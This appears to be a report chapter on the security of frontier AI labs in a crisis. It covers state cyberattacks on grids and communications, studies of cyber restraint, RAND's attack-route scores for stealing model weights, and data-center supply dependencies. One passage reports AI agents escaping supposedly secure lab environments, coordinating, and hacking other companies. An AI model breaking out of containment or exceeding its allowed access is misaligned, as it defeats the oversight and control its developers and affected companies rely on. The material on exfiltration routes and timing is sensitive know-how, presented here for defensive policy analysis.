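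The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took months of preparation to cause a short blackout. The American grid industry's security center and the SANS Institute, a training organization, reconstructed it in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The hackers entered the power companies' office networks months beforehand through infected email attachments. They collected passwords, including those staff used to log in to the control systems remotely. On December 23 they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers at one substation after another. They also overwrote the software in devices that relayed commands to the substations, and flooded a call center with fake calls so that customers couldn't report outages. Engineers restored power the same day by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies' control systems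 stayed impaired for months.

The 2016 attackers automated the last step with malware that used the grid's control protocols, but power was back in just over an hour. Missiles did far more damage. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in June 2024 that Russian strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. At full output, that capacity could generate in under two minutes as much electricity as the 2016 attack cut off.

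Russia sometimes attacked Ukraine's power grid with hacking and missiles at the same time. In October 2022 the Russian hacking group Sandworm tripped breakers at a substation on the same day that Russia began mass missile strikes on the power system, as the American security company Mandiant reported in *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (2023). The hackers sent the commands through the control system's own software. Mandiant thought they had had access to that system for up to three months, but could not tell whether they had timed the blackout to match the missiles.

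Hackers have done more harm to communications. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border on February 24, 2022, attackers entered the management network of the American satellite company Viasat through a badly configured remote-access device and sent a command that erased the memory of customers' modems. Ukrainian users lost their connections, and operators lost remote monitoring of 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept generating power. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The attackers who hit the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar wiped thousands of virtual servers after being inside the network since at least May 2023, according to Ukraine's security service. Both operations relied on long preparation and hit one company that served many users, as a frontier lab does.

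The attack on Poland's energy sites came in peacetime. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, reported in January 2026 that the attackers had damaged control equipment at wind and solar farms beyond remote repair. They had also tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software stopped them. CERT Polska linked the attack to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service, whereas the Slovak company ESET blamed Sandworm with medium confidence. Either way, a state had apparently tried to damage a NATO member's energy supply in midwinter. The attack hit many small sites, and the grid stayed stable without them.

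The United States has used the same methods. *The New York Times* reported that American hackers cut the power in Caracas and interfered with radar as the January 2026 raid began, then restored the power. Venezuelan officials said strikes had also damaged substations, which may explain why some districts waited much longer for electricity. In the Iran war, American and Israeli cyber operations reportedly disrupted Iranian command and sensor networks ahead of the first airstrikes. As with Viasat, these operations were valuable because they disabled systems in the first hours of an attack, when even a short outage can matter a great deal.

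### Crises before war, and crises without one

Most of those attacks came during a war or at its outbreak, so they are weak evidence of how states behave while they still hope, or pretend, to avoid one. Russia's conduct in the months before the 2022 invasion is more informative. In mid-January, hackers defaced about 70 Ukrainian government websites and planted data-wiping malware in several organizations. In mid-February, a flood of junk traffic disrupted two large banks and the defense ministry's website. On February 23, a second, wider wave of wiping malware hit hundreds of computers. But Russia left the electricity running and did not attack the satellite network until just before the invasion. It seems to have saved its most valuable access for the war it had already planned.

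Taiwan's experience was milder still. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited in August 2022, China fired missiles into the waters around the island. Junk traffic took the presidential office's website offline for about 20 minutes, and hackers put insults to Pelosi on screens in convenience stores and a railway station. Audrey Tang, the digital minister, said that traffic aimed at government sites on the day Pelosi arrived was 23 times the previous daily record. The cyberattacks were nuisance attacks that anyone could mount, and no one reported damage to the island's grid.

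In January 2026 Taiwan's National Security Bureau published a broader count, which recorded an average of 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day against critical infrastructure in 2025, 6% more than the year before, and a tenfold increase against the energy sector. Most of these attempts were automated probes, which take the attacker almost no effort. The bureau also reported that hacking intensified during 23 of the 40 joint combat patrols that Chinese forces flew and sailed around the island. This is weak evidence of coordination, because if hacking were equally likely to rise or fall during any patrol, it would rise in 23 or more of them about one time in five by chance.

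The 2020 confrontation between China and India, both nuclear powers, is the closest parallel to a great-power crisis. A border clash that June killed at least 20 Indian soldiers. Recorded Future, an American security company, reported in *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector* (2021) that a Chinese-linked group had meanwhile penetrated ten Indian power organizations, including four of the five centers that balance the country's regional grids. Some Indian officials suspected the group of causing a blackout in Mumbai that October, but Recorded Future could not substantiate the link, and India's power minister blamed human error. If the company was right about the intrusions, the group gained more access that could be used for sabotage during the crisis, but there is no proof that it used that access to cause damage.

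These cases suggest that hidden access and low-level disruption increase in a crisis while destructive attacks remain rare. But there are only a few cases, and neither side in any of them believed that the other's AI might decide the outcome.

### Studies of restraint, and their critics

Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) uses daily records of more than 1,800 cyberattacks and more than 26,000 violent events in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016 to test whether a rise in one led to a rise in the other on later days. Hacking had little or no effect on the fighting, and the fighting did not reliably lead to more hacking. Data from Syria's civil war gave a similar result. But most of the cyberattacks in the Ukrainian data were simple, such as flooding websites with traffic. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary hacking does not rise and fall with the fighting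 from day to day, but much weaker evidence about a rare operation that a state has spent years preparing.

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) helps explain why cyber operations often disappoint. He argues that hackers want speed, intensity and control, but can gain one only at the expense of the other two. A fast attack is usually weak, and a powerful one takes a long time to prepare or is likely to escape the attackers' control. Using interviews, leaked documents and forensic evidence, he examined five Russian operations against Ukraine and found that these limits reduced the strategic value of all five. The attacks on Ukraine's grid took well over a year to prepare and cut power for a few hours. NotPetya, the destructive malware that Russia released through Ukrainian accounting software in 2017, spread around the world and cost companies an estimated $10 billion, much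 of it in countries that Russia had no evident wish to hurt.

*Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2023), a CSIS study by Grace Mueller, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, compared 47 Russian cyber incidents between late November 2021 and early May 2022 with those of earlier years. It found that attacks became more frequent but not more severe. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment reached a similar view in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022). Destructive attacks surged around the 2022 invasion, but Russia could not keep up the pace. Bateman thought the attacks might have helped modestly at the start and achieved almost nothing afterwards. This is what one would expect from an attacker that uses up access it gained in advance and then needs months to rebuild it.

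*The Myth of the Missing Cyberwar* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2022), by NATO officials David Cattler and Daniel Black, argued early in the war that outsiders were underrating Russian hackers, who it said had disrupted Ukrainian government and military communications in the opening days. Ukraine also had eight years of practice and unusual help from Microsoft and other Western companies, so another country's networks might have done worse. These objections are strongest for the first days of the war and weaker for the months that followed, when there was still no cyberattack comparable to the missile strikes.

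*Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises* (2022), by Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, makes the best-known argument that cyber operations can calm a crisis. It argues that because their effects are limited and the attacker can deny them, a leader who wants to avoid war can respond with a hack, satisfy those who demand action, and leave the other side room to ignore it. The confrontation of June 2019 fits this account. After Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes. American hackers instead disabled a database that the Revolutionary Guards used to plan attacks on tankers, and the two countries did not go to war.

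In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force when the damage came from hackers. This suggests that a hacked data center would provoke less anger than a bombed one. A rival might therefore expect a mild response and be more tempted to hack one. The Lonergans also describe restraint as choosing a cyberattack over a missile, so a crisis that ended peacefully could still harm the labs.

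In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis accept that states have mostly used cyberattacks to relieve pressure, but argue that this held because major powers were not close to war. In an acute crisis, cyberattacks could instead add to the pressure, because a side that expects war gains from striking first, while its access still works. A wargame with 580 players, run by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer and described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), gives this some support. Teams that had a secret way to hack the rival's nuclear command system generally used it, often without seeing much danger in doing so. The players had nothing real at stake, but governments have faced too few crises of this kind for anyone to say that they would be more careful.

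The studies can count only operations that someone noticed, identified and published, so hidden sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, would be missing from all of them. They also measure averages, while the danger to a lab comes from one exceptional operation, which could happen in the worst crisis even if states show restraint in the average one.

### From the Gulf to the labs' home countries

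Iran could reach the Amazon sites with cheap drones from across a narrow sea. It was already under heavy bombardment, so it had little more to lose from exposure, and it claimed responsibility. American labs train their models mostly in the United States. China's conventional missiles can reach American bases on Guam but not the US mainland, and a long-range missile with a conventional warhead looks much like a nuclear one to the side that detects it. A missile strike on a data center in Texas is therefore very unlikely in a crisis, and even in an open war over Taiwan it would risk a far larger war.

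Chinese sites are more exposed to conventional weapons. American bombers flew from Missouri to strike Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States has ships and aircraft with long-range cruise missiles in the western Pacific. But China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's, and a strike on Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the homeland of a nuclear power, so these sites too are mainly at risk in an open war.

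Distance protects targets less than it once did. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at air bases, including one more than 4,000 kilometers from the front. The operation took about a year and a half to prepare. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A data center is larger than a bomber and easier to find. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, whereas a government in a crisis would have to expect such an attack to start a war.

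Hacking can reach across an ocean at much lower risk than a physical attack. Iran's missiles could not reach the United States, but Iranian-linked hackers attacked the American medical equipment maker Stryker in March 2026. Russia's hackers may have mattered little in Ukraine partly because Russia could fire missiles at the same targets. An attacker without that option has more reason to invest in hacking, as China's long Volt Typhoon intrusions suggest. The finding that cyberattacks add little in war could therefore understate what China and the United States would try against each other's data centers in a crisis where bombing was ruled out.

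Even a successful cyberattack on the grid would probably disrupt a data center only briefly, because the blackouts that hackers have caused lasted hours and data centers have backup power. An outage of a few hours would do little to slow a rival's AI research, but it would be a good way to deprive the rival's armed forces of a model at the start of an attack, much as Ukraine lost satellite links at the start of Russia's 2022 invasion.

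Labs could recover from losing a site, as Amazon's customers did, only if they had computing capacity elsewhere. A copy of the weights in another region would preserve the model but not replace the chips. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that few people realize how scarce computing capacity is. A lab already using all of its chips could move its model only by stopping other work. The damaged sites in the Gulf still lacked replacement equipment after half a year.

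Some of the labs' computing will also be outside their home countries. A rival that wanted to hurt an American company would find a campus in the Gulf an easier choice than one in Texas, because the attack would hit a smaller state's territory instead of American soil. Iran has struck such sites only in open war. In the autumn it only threatened them, and as of November 30 CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes* had found no reported attack linked to the latest threat, even with an American naval blockade in place.

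## Expert assessments of whether labs could withstand a state

Recent wars show how states attack power companies and cloud data centers, but not how a frontier lab would fare against a state that had made stealing its weights a priority. The best public evidence on that is the judgment of professionals who attack and defend such systems. Most of them use the scale RAND published in 2024, so their assessments depend partly on how RAND built it.

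### How RAND built its scale

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the OC and SL grades, draws mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such organizations before. Six came from government national security work, six from the security industry, and two specialized in insider threats. More than half of the experts had therefore worked at the labs, but probably far fewer had worked on the most secret state operations, which the top of the scale describes.

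The researchers listed the routes an attacker could use to gain access to a model's weights. They kept a route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. This left 38 routes in nine categories. Some are software attacks, such as exploiting a flaw that the lab has not fixed. Others need people on site, as when thieves posing as overnight janitors put password-recording devices on computers at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui.

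The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each attacker grade. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, a 5 means more than 80%, and each score in between covers 20 percentage points. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The researchers showed them tentative scores, asked what looked wrong, and held workshops where they could debate the scores. The published scores are rounded summaries of opinion, not strict averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers.

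RAND then used the scores to sort defenses into security levels. Each defense belongs to the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the route it blocks. For example, criminal groups score 1 on breaking into tamper-resistant hardware and routine state operations score 2, so protection against such break-ins starts at SL4. The researchers adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

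### What top priority adds

The table gives RAND's scores for eight of the 38 routes. Its last row counts how many of the 38 scored 4 or 5, the scores for a chance of success above 60%.

| Route to the weights | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a large stock of zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
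| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting past digital locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Routes (of 38) scoring 4 or 5 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

RAND counts eight routes that only states can realistically use, but applying its own rule to its table gives nine. The extra one seems to be military takeover, which scores above 1 only at OC5.

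A routine state operation has five more attack routes with good odds of success than a criminal group has, and a top-priority state operation has 11 more than a routine one. If a crisis made a lab a top priority for a rival, the lab would therefore face a much wider range of such attacks, even from a state that had been trying to get in all along.

The kind of attack would change too, with a top-priority operation mainly adding spies and break-ins. Scores for six routes rise by two points between OC4 (a routine state operation) and OC5 (a top-priority one). Four of them are in the table: getting an agent hired, reaching an isolated network, getting past locks and alarms, and breaking in armed. The other two are using money or legal pressure on the organization and obtaining access with its leaders' consent. Scores for ordinary software attacks rise little, because a routine state operation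 already scores 4 or 5 on most of them.

A crisis may last only a few weeks, which is too short for a government to train a researcher and get that person hired by a lab. But RAND points out that labs hire by similar criteria, so a state can train agents long before it picks a target. An agent placed in peacetime would be useful in a crisis, as hidden access to a power grid would be.

RAND's experts scored attacks on an imagined average technology company with SL1 protection, and they counted a route as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. The scores are therefore not the chance that a lab loses its weights. A theft usually takes several such steps. If it took four, each with an 80% chance of success, the theft would succeed about 41% of the time. The odds would be higher if the attacker had alternatives at each step and lower if the lab were well defended.

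The scores also apply to a single operation. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Attempts on the same lab are not independent, since a defense that stops one may stop the others, but a state able to run more than 100 OC4 operations a year can keep trying.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, and about what SL1 and SL2 should require. They differed over details of SL3 and more fundamentally over SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

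That is a very wide range on the point that matters most for a crisis, and a single score can hide it. If half of a panel gave a route a 10% chance and the other half 90%, the midpoint would be 50% and the score 3, although no panelist gave that estimate. Something similar may have happened with model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights from a model's answers. Some experts thought it very easy and others obviously infeasible, and RAND gave it a 2 for routine state operations and a 3 for top-priority ones. Experts also disagreed widely about large stocks of zero-days and about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions.

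Secrecy explains some of this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Experts who rely on published cases will therefore tend to underestimate what states can do, and those who have seen classified cases can't describe them to persuade the others.

The disagreement probably owes more to the harm that security measures would do to productivity and collaboration, since the most disputed SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would do the most harm. Some experts insisted that labs could not secure weights without limiting access to the low tens of people, while others called such a limit unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts disagreed just as strongly about restricting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Almost half of the panel worked at companies that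 would have to operate under these measures, which could have influenced their views of what is necessary.

The experts agreed that insiders are a serious danger. They also thought confidential computing, which protects the weights even while chips are using them, would be a major improvement, although it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic secrets with a separate group of 20 experts, half of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They found 44 routes, six of them new, including former employees and people coaxed into revealing secrets in conversation. The group was most concerned about human intelligence, meaning spies and the staff they recruit or deceive. It rated several routes, such as exposed passwords and careless settings, as feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the defender's mistakes.

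The experts in this later study answered yes or no on whether each route was feasible, and the researchers converted their answers to a five-point score. A middling score may therefore mean that the experts disagreed, not that the route had an even chance of success. A lab may also reach level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its secrets, so a rating for the weights may overstate the security of the rest of the lab.

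### Assumptions that a crisis would strain

RAND's score for an attack route is the chance that the target has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to do so despite the cost and risk. A crisis could change the attacker's willingness overnight, even if the lab's defenses and the attacker's skill stayed the same.

The score for military takeover depends heavily on a state's willingness to attempt it. It is the lowest score in the table, but RAND's appendix says that seizing a facility by force is "not too difficult" for a state, whose soldiers train for much harder targets. The enormous cost and likely retaliation hold states back. Suppose that a top-priority operation has a 90% chance of being able to seize a site, and that a government would be willing to order it in 30% of cases. The combined chance is 27%, which is a score of 2. If a crisis raised willingness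 to 60%, the chance would rise to 54% and the score to 3. If fear of starting a war cut willingness to 10%, the chance would fall to 9% and the score to 1.

These numbers are invented, but they show that we can't tell from the scores whether a crisis makes theft more likely. The scores include a peacetime guess about how much a state would hold back, and the theory of crises gives reasons to revise that guess in either direction.

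To seize an American data center by force, a foreign army would first have to reach the United States. RAND's main example of such a seizure is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the army sent armed soldiers into data centers across its own country. A takeover is therefore more plausible where a lab rents computing abroad, or where the lab's own government wants the weights. RAND warns that its analysis understates the danger in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations. Chinese labs have little chance of keeping anything from their government, and American labs might find it hard to refuse theirs in a crisis.

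An armed break-in needs far fewer people, and a top-priority operation scores 4 on this method. RAND imagines trained agents who might drug the guards or use violence, and expects them to be easier to trace to their sponsor than ordinary burglars. But ordinary criminals can also succeed, as when robbers at a Chicago data center overpowered a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers in the fourth break-in there in two years.

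Most of RAND's analysis of states also assumes that the thief wants to remain unnoticed. Much of the protection at SL3 and SL4 relies on detection through logs, alerts and delayed review of unusual activity. A government that expected war within days might not care if the lab noticed. Copying four terabytes of weights takes about nine hours at one gigabit per second, and about 37 days at a hundredth of that speed. A thief who needs to stay hidden has to copy slowly, which gives the lab weeks to notice. If the thief copies at full speed instead, an alarm helps only if someone with the authority to cut the connection acts within hours. The hardware limits on outgoing data that RAND lists at SL4 would slow either thief, but the experts disagreed on whether they are workable.

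RAND's scale covers only theft, so it leaves out poisoned training data, and some of the defenses it lists would help against sabotage only as a side effect. The backups required at SL1 would allow a lab to restore deleted weights, and the regular comparison of systems with a trusted copy at SL3 might reveal some tampering. A lab's level does not show how long it could train or run models after losing its power supply.

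Sabotage can also make theft easier. RAND describes how an attacker might disrupt an important service so that staff, hurrying to fix it, connect outside equipment to a network that should stay isolated. A wave of outages in a crisis would create many such emergencies, whether or not the thief had caused them. Isolation is hard to maintain even in normal times. One expert told RAND that American classified networks meant to have no link to the internet accidentally communicated with it about 300 times a year.

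### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. That level should stop criminal groups and most insiders, but it is two levels below SL5, which RAND matched to a top-priority state operation.

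Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' defenses, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully" at SL3, which she called far below what they would need against a state as capable as China. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who had earlier led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs could do much more and the government should require it. She thought the companies' security spending did not match the dangers they describe.

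Anthropic disputed how the article characterized the reviews, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and Reuters could not confirm the story. Anthropic's objection has some force, because outside reviewers can miss defenses that a company keeps secret for good reason, but they can just as easily miss weaknesses that only an insider would see.

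In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic described its security as insufficient for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Faisal reports that Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who combine several zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that standard, but said it was investing heavily to do so.

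The company's admission that its defenses would not reliably stop a leading state is better evidence of that weakness than the anonymous ratings, because the company knows its own systems and has little to gain from appearing weak. Its statement about other developers is much weaker evidence, since it can't inspect their systems. The more specific estimate, SL3 or just below it, rests on the outside reviews and the two unnamed people.

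The small difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 could still matter because defenses against insiders begin at SL3. A lab below that level may not reliably stop a dishonest employee acting alone, such as Linwei Ding at Google, let alone one backed by a foreign intelligence service.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the security rating describes the labs, not their models. The rating therefore doesn't show whether a lab guards its strongest unreleased model more tightly than the rest, which is what a state would most want to know. The article doesn't rate Google, xAI or any Chinese developer.

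The companies now hold valuable secrets besides their models' weights. On December 2, the NSA warned that recent undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies were a significant threat to the encryption that protects communications and finance. The warning came two days before the *Financial Times* article and in effect gave every rival intelligence service a reason to steal from these companies. Mehta reports that US officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both developed software that could break certain encryption standards. Such software would be immediately useful to an intelligence service. It could also be tiny compared with a model's weights, so limits on how fast data leaves the building would do little to protect it.

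Rosen said better security would require the labs to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These steps would also slow the development of new models. She wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, which would help the labs' staff catch up with what the government knows about state attackers.

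Even a perfect inspection would only show whether a lab has the measures that experts think sufficient. RAND presents its levels as a rough planning tool, not a standard that certifies safety. It notes that organizations that invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, have suffered severe breaches. A low rating is therefore more informative than a high one, because missing defenses leave a lab vulnerable, while a lab with every listed defense could still be breached by an attack the experts hadn't thought of.

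### What the companies promise

The leading developers have published frameworks that tie security to what a model can do. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels. They recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, about SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and about SL4 for models that could automate it. They did not recommend SL5 for any model. DeepMind argued that one company's security does much less good if its rivals don't match it, so it framed the levels partly as advice to the whole field.

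OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets a "High" threshold of dangerous capability, above which a model needs strong security controls, and a higher "Critical" threshold. OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reached Critical before the company had worked out adequate safeguards and security. In August 2026 it paused some work after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). OpenAI paused because of what the technology might do, not because someone might steal it.

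These promises require labs to strengthen security as their models become more capable, but not as relations between governments worsen. A lab could keep every promise and still have only its peacetime protections when a blockade of Taiwan began. Many of the stronger defenses take years to build, so a lab couldn't add them after the crisis began.

DeepMind's levels also depend on a company noticing when its model crosses a threshold. If it notices late, the weights will sit for a time behind weaker defenses than its framework recommends. Tightening security afterwards would not recover any copy a spy had already made.

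### AI-aided hacking and scores from 2024

RAND warned that its scores described what was feasible at the time. It marked seven of the 38 routes as likely to change very quickly, including tricking staff, guessing passwords and attacking the software that AI systems run on. It did not mark the two routes that depend on finding zero-days. In April 2026, less than two years after RAND's report, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because of a leap in its ability to find them.

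Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If the trend has held, other models would have reached the same ability to exploit flaws around November 2026. The review therefore suggests that labs should expect attackers to turn a known flaw into a working attack much faster than in 2024, leaving less time to install a fix. It gives less reason to think that attackers now have far more unknown flaws to choose from.

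An attacker may need very few people to break into a frontier lab. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented the case as evidence of how vulnerable frontier labs are. A team of three is much closer in size to RAND's OC2 attacker, a single professional, than to the 100 specialists in a routine state operation. But access to some of a company's systems does not necessarily give access to its model weights, which even an SL2 lab keeps on separate, encrypted servers. The break-in was also part of a bug-hunting program (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*), so its purpose was to find weaknesses before a hostile hacker did.

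On RAND's scale, this kind of help should raise the scores of weak attackers most. Amateurs score 1 on finding and using a single zero-day and professionals score 2. Routine state operations already score 5, the maximum, so their score would not rise even if they improved. A lab at SL3 may therefore face criminals who are more capable than that level was designed to stop.

AI agents mainly give states more labor and save them time. RAND grades attackers by their people, time and money, and agents can replace some of the people. RAND's routine state operation has 100 specialists for a year. If AI made each of them ten times as productive, they could finish in about five weeks, so a state could start after a crisis had begun. The factor of ten is a guess, and the speedup would apply only to the technical work. Recruiting an employee, or waiting for someone to open a phishing email, would take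 about as long as before.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, describe OpenAI's agents communicating and working together before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Nobody stole weights in these cases, but stolen weights would also have to get from inside the lab to the internet, and a barrier that a lab's own software can cross may not stop an intruder with the same tools. RAND considered the danger of attackers tricking a model into running code for them, which it scored at 4 for criminals and states alike, but not the danger of agents breaking out on their own.

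AI helps defenders as well. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Frontier labs can also use their strongest models on their own code before anyone outside has them. RAND expects a security team at SL4 to be able to discover zero-days itself, a skill that was rare in 2024 and is now much easier to acquire.

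The value of this advantage depends on how fast a lab can fix the flaws it finds. The lab can repair its own code at once, but it has to wait for suppliers to fix theirs, and every update risks breaking something. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have not yet fixed. Better tools on both sides will probably favor a lab that has little software to protect and updates it quickly. Few frontier labs fit that description, because their researchers rely on large amounts of fast-changing outside code. RAND judged such AI software to be less secure than most.

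Better software would still not stop coercion or planted insiders, the routes of attack that improve most when a state makes a lab its top priority. Even an AI system that found every flaw in a lab's code would not stop an employee from giving in to threats against family abroad. A spy who joined the company two years before the crisis would need only an ordinary login, not the capable model that Rao's and CBS's hackers needed.

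## Engineering assessments of data centers, power supply and training runs

RAND's security levels rate how well a lab protects its weights from theft. A saboteur may not need access to the weights, because a lab also depends on buildings, electricity and a lot of equipment from other companies. Engineers understand many of these dependencies well because accidents expose them far more often than attacks do.

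### What a large site needs

A large AI data center draws electricity from high-voltage lines, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the chips can use. The chips turn almost all of that power into heat, so cooling equipment has to run whenever they do. Fast network links connect the chips to one another, and others connect the site to the outside world. If the grid fails, batteries take over at once. Owners install them only to cover brief disturbances or the time it takes to start a generator, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the grids of the United States and much of Canada. Generators can then power the site for as long as the owner keeps them fueled.

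The length of an outage depends mostly on whether spare parts are available. Staff can replace a failed server or cable from stock within hours. Heavy electrical equipment takes far longer to replace because factories build much of it to order and already have long queues. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Gladstone AI found that many critical components were on back-order for several years and that gas turbines were sold out across the market. IFP (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that the government use emergency production law to give AI projects priority for turbines and transformers.

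In a crisis over Taiwan, replacement chips might be even scarcer. Gladstone calculated that the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, could make enough processors for about 11.5 million Nvidia H100s a year if it made nothing else. But another plant must join each processor to its memory before it can be used, a step called packaging, and in early 2025 almost all of TSMC's capacity for packaging AI chips was in Taiwan.

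Serving users is easier to spread across sites than training. To serve users, a lab runs many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips, and can send requests elsewhere when one site fails. A training run uses thousands of chips for a single calculation. The chips have to exchange results after every step before starting the next, so labs keep them close together, and one broken link can hold up all of them. A lab that serves users from five equal sites loses a fifth of its capacity when one goes down, but if it loses the site that holds the training run, the run stops until the lab finds as many chips somewhere else.

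Security requirements could make this concentration worse. The draft SL5 standard would keep the most sensitive weights inside a single building and physically limit how fast data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

### Gladstone's site visit

Gladstone's study, published in April 2025, is the best-known public assessment of how easily someone could disable an AI data center. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, former government hackers, lab researchers and executives of companies that build data centers. In November 2024 they visited a data center that housed AI clusters for one of the largest cloud companies, together with former special forces and intelligence professionals.

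One operator estimated that an attacker with the right parts could strike a key component for less than $20,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Gladstone, which valued the facility at about $2 billion, withheld the method and the component. It said that cheap additions to a building would block the simplest versions of the attack.

Gladstone feared Chinese "trojan horses" because, by its account, most transformer substations contain Chinese components, as do many generators, cables and backup power units. A former intelligence official told Gladstone that the only sure defense was to control every step from the mine to final assembly. Server boards raise a similar problem. Each carries a small management chip that monitors the machine even when it is switched off, and one Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these chips. Gladstone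 expected moving such production to the United States or its allies to take years.

Much of this evidence is hard to check. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, and Gladstone describes only one site visit in any detail. The cost and repair time are untested estimates from two people. Gladstone cites a Christian Broadcasting Network news story, not an engineering report, for its statement that hidden electronics have turned up in Chinese-made transformers. The firm also advises the US government on AI security, which gives it some incentive to raise alarm.

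TIME reported that Gladstone had heard of one theft of intellectual property from an American company's AI data center, and of one attack on a component at another site that would have shut the site for months had it succeeded. TIME named neither company. OpenAI told TIME that the study's claims about OpenAI's security appeared outdated. Greg Allen of CSIS agreed that Chinese intelligence outmatches American AI companies' defenders, but he was referring to theft, and his example was a criminal gang that had stolen from Nvidia.

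The Amazon sites that Iran hit in March 2026 were still out of service more than six months later, which supports the estimate of repair time, although renewed strikes slowed the repairs. The case doesn't show whether a small covert team could do as much damage in a country at peace. American policy also seems not to have caught up with the supply problem. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (June 2026) still called for a new federal body to coordinate the dependencies between sectors, and for more data centers to provide redundancy.

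### How data centers can upset the grid

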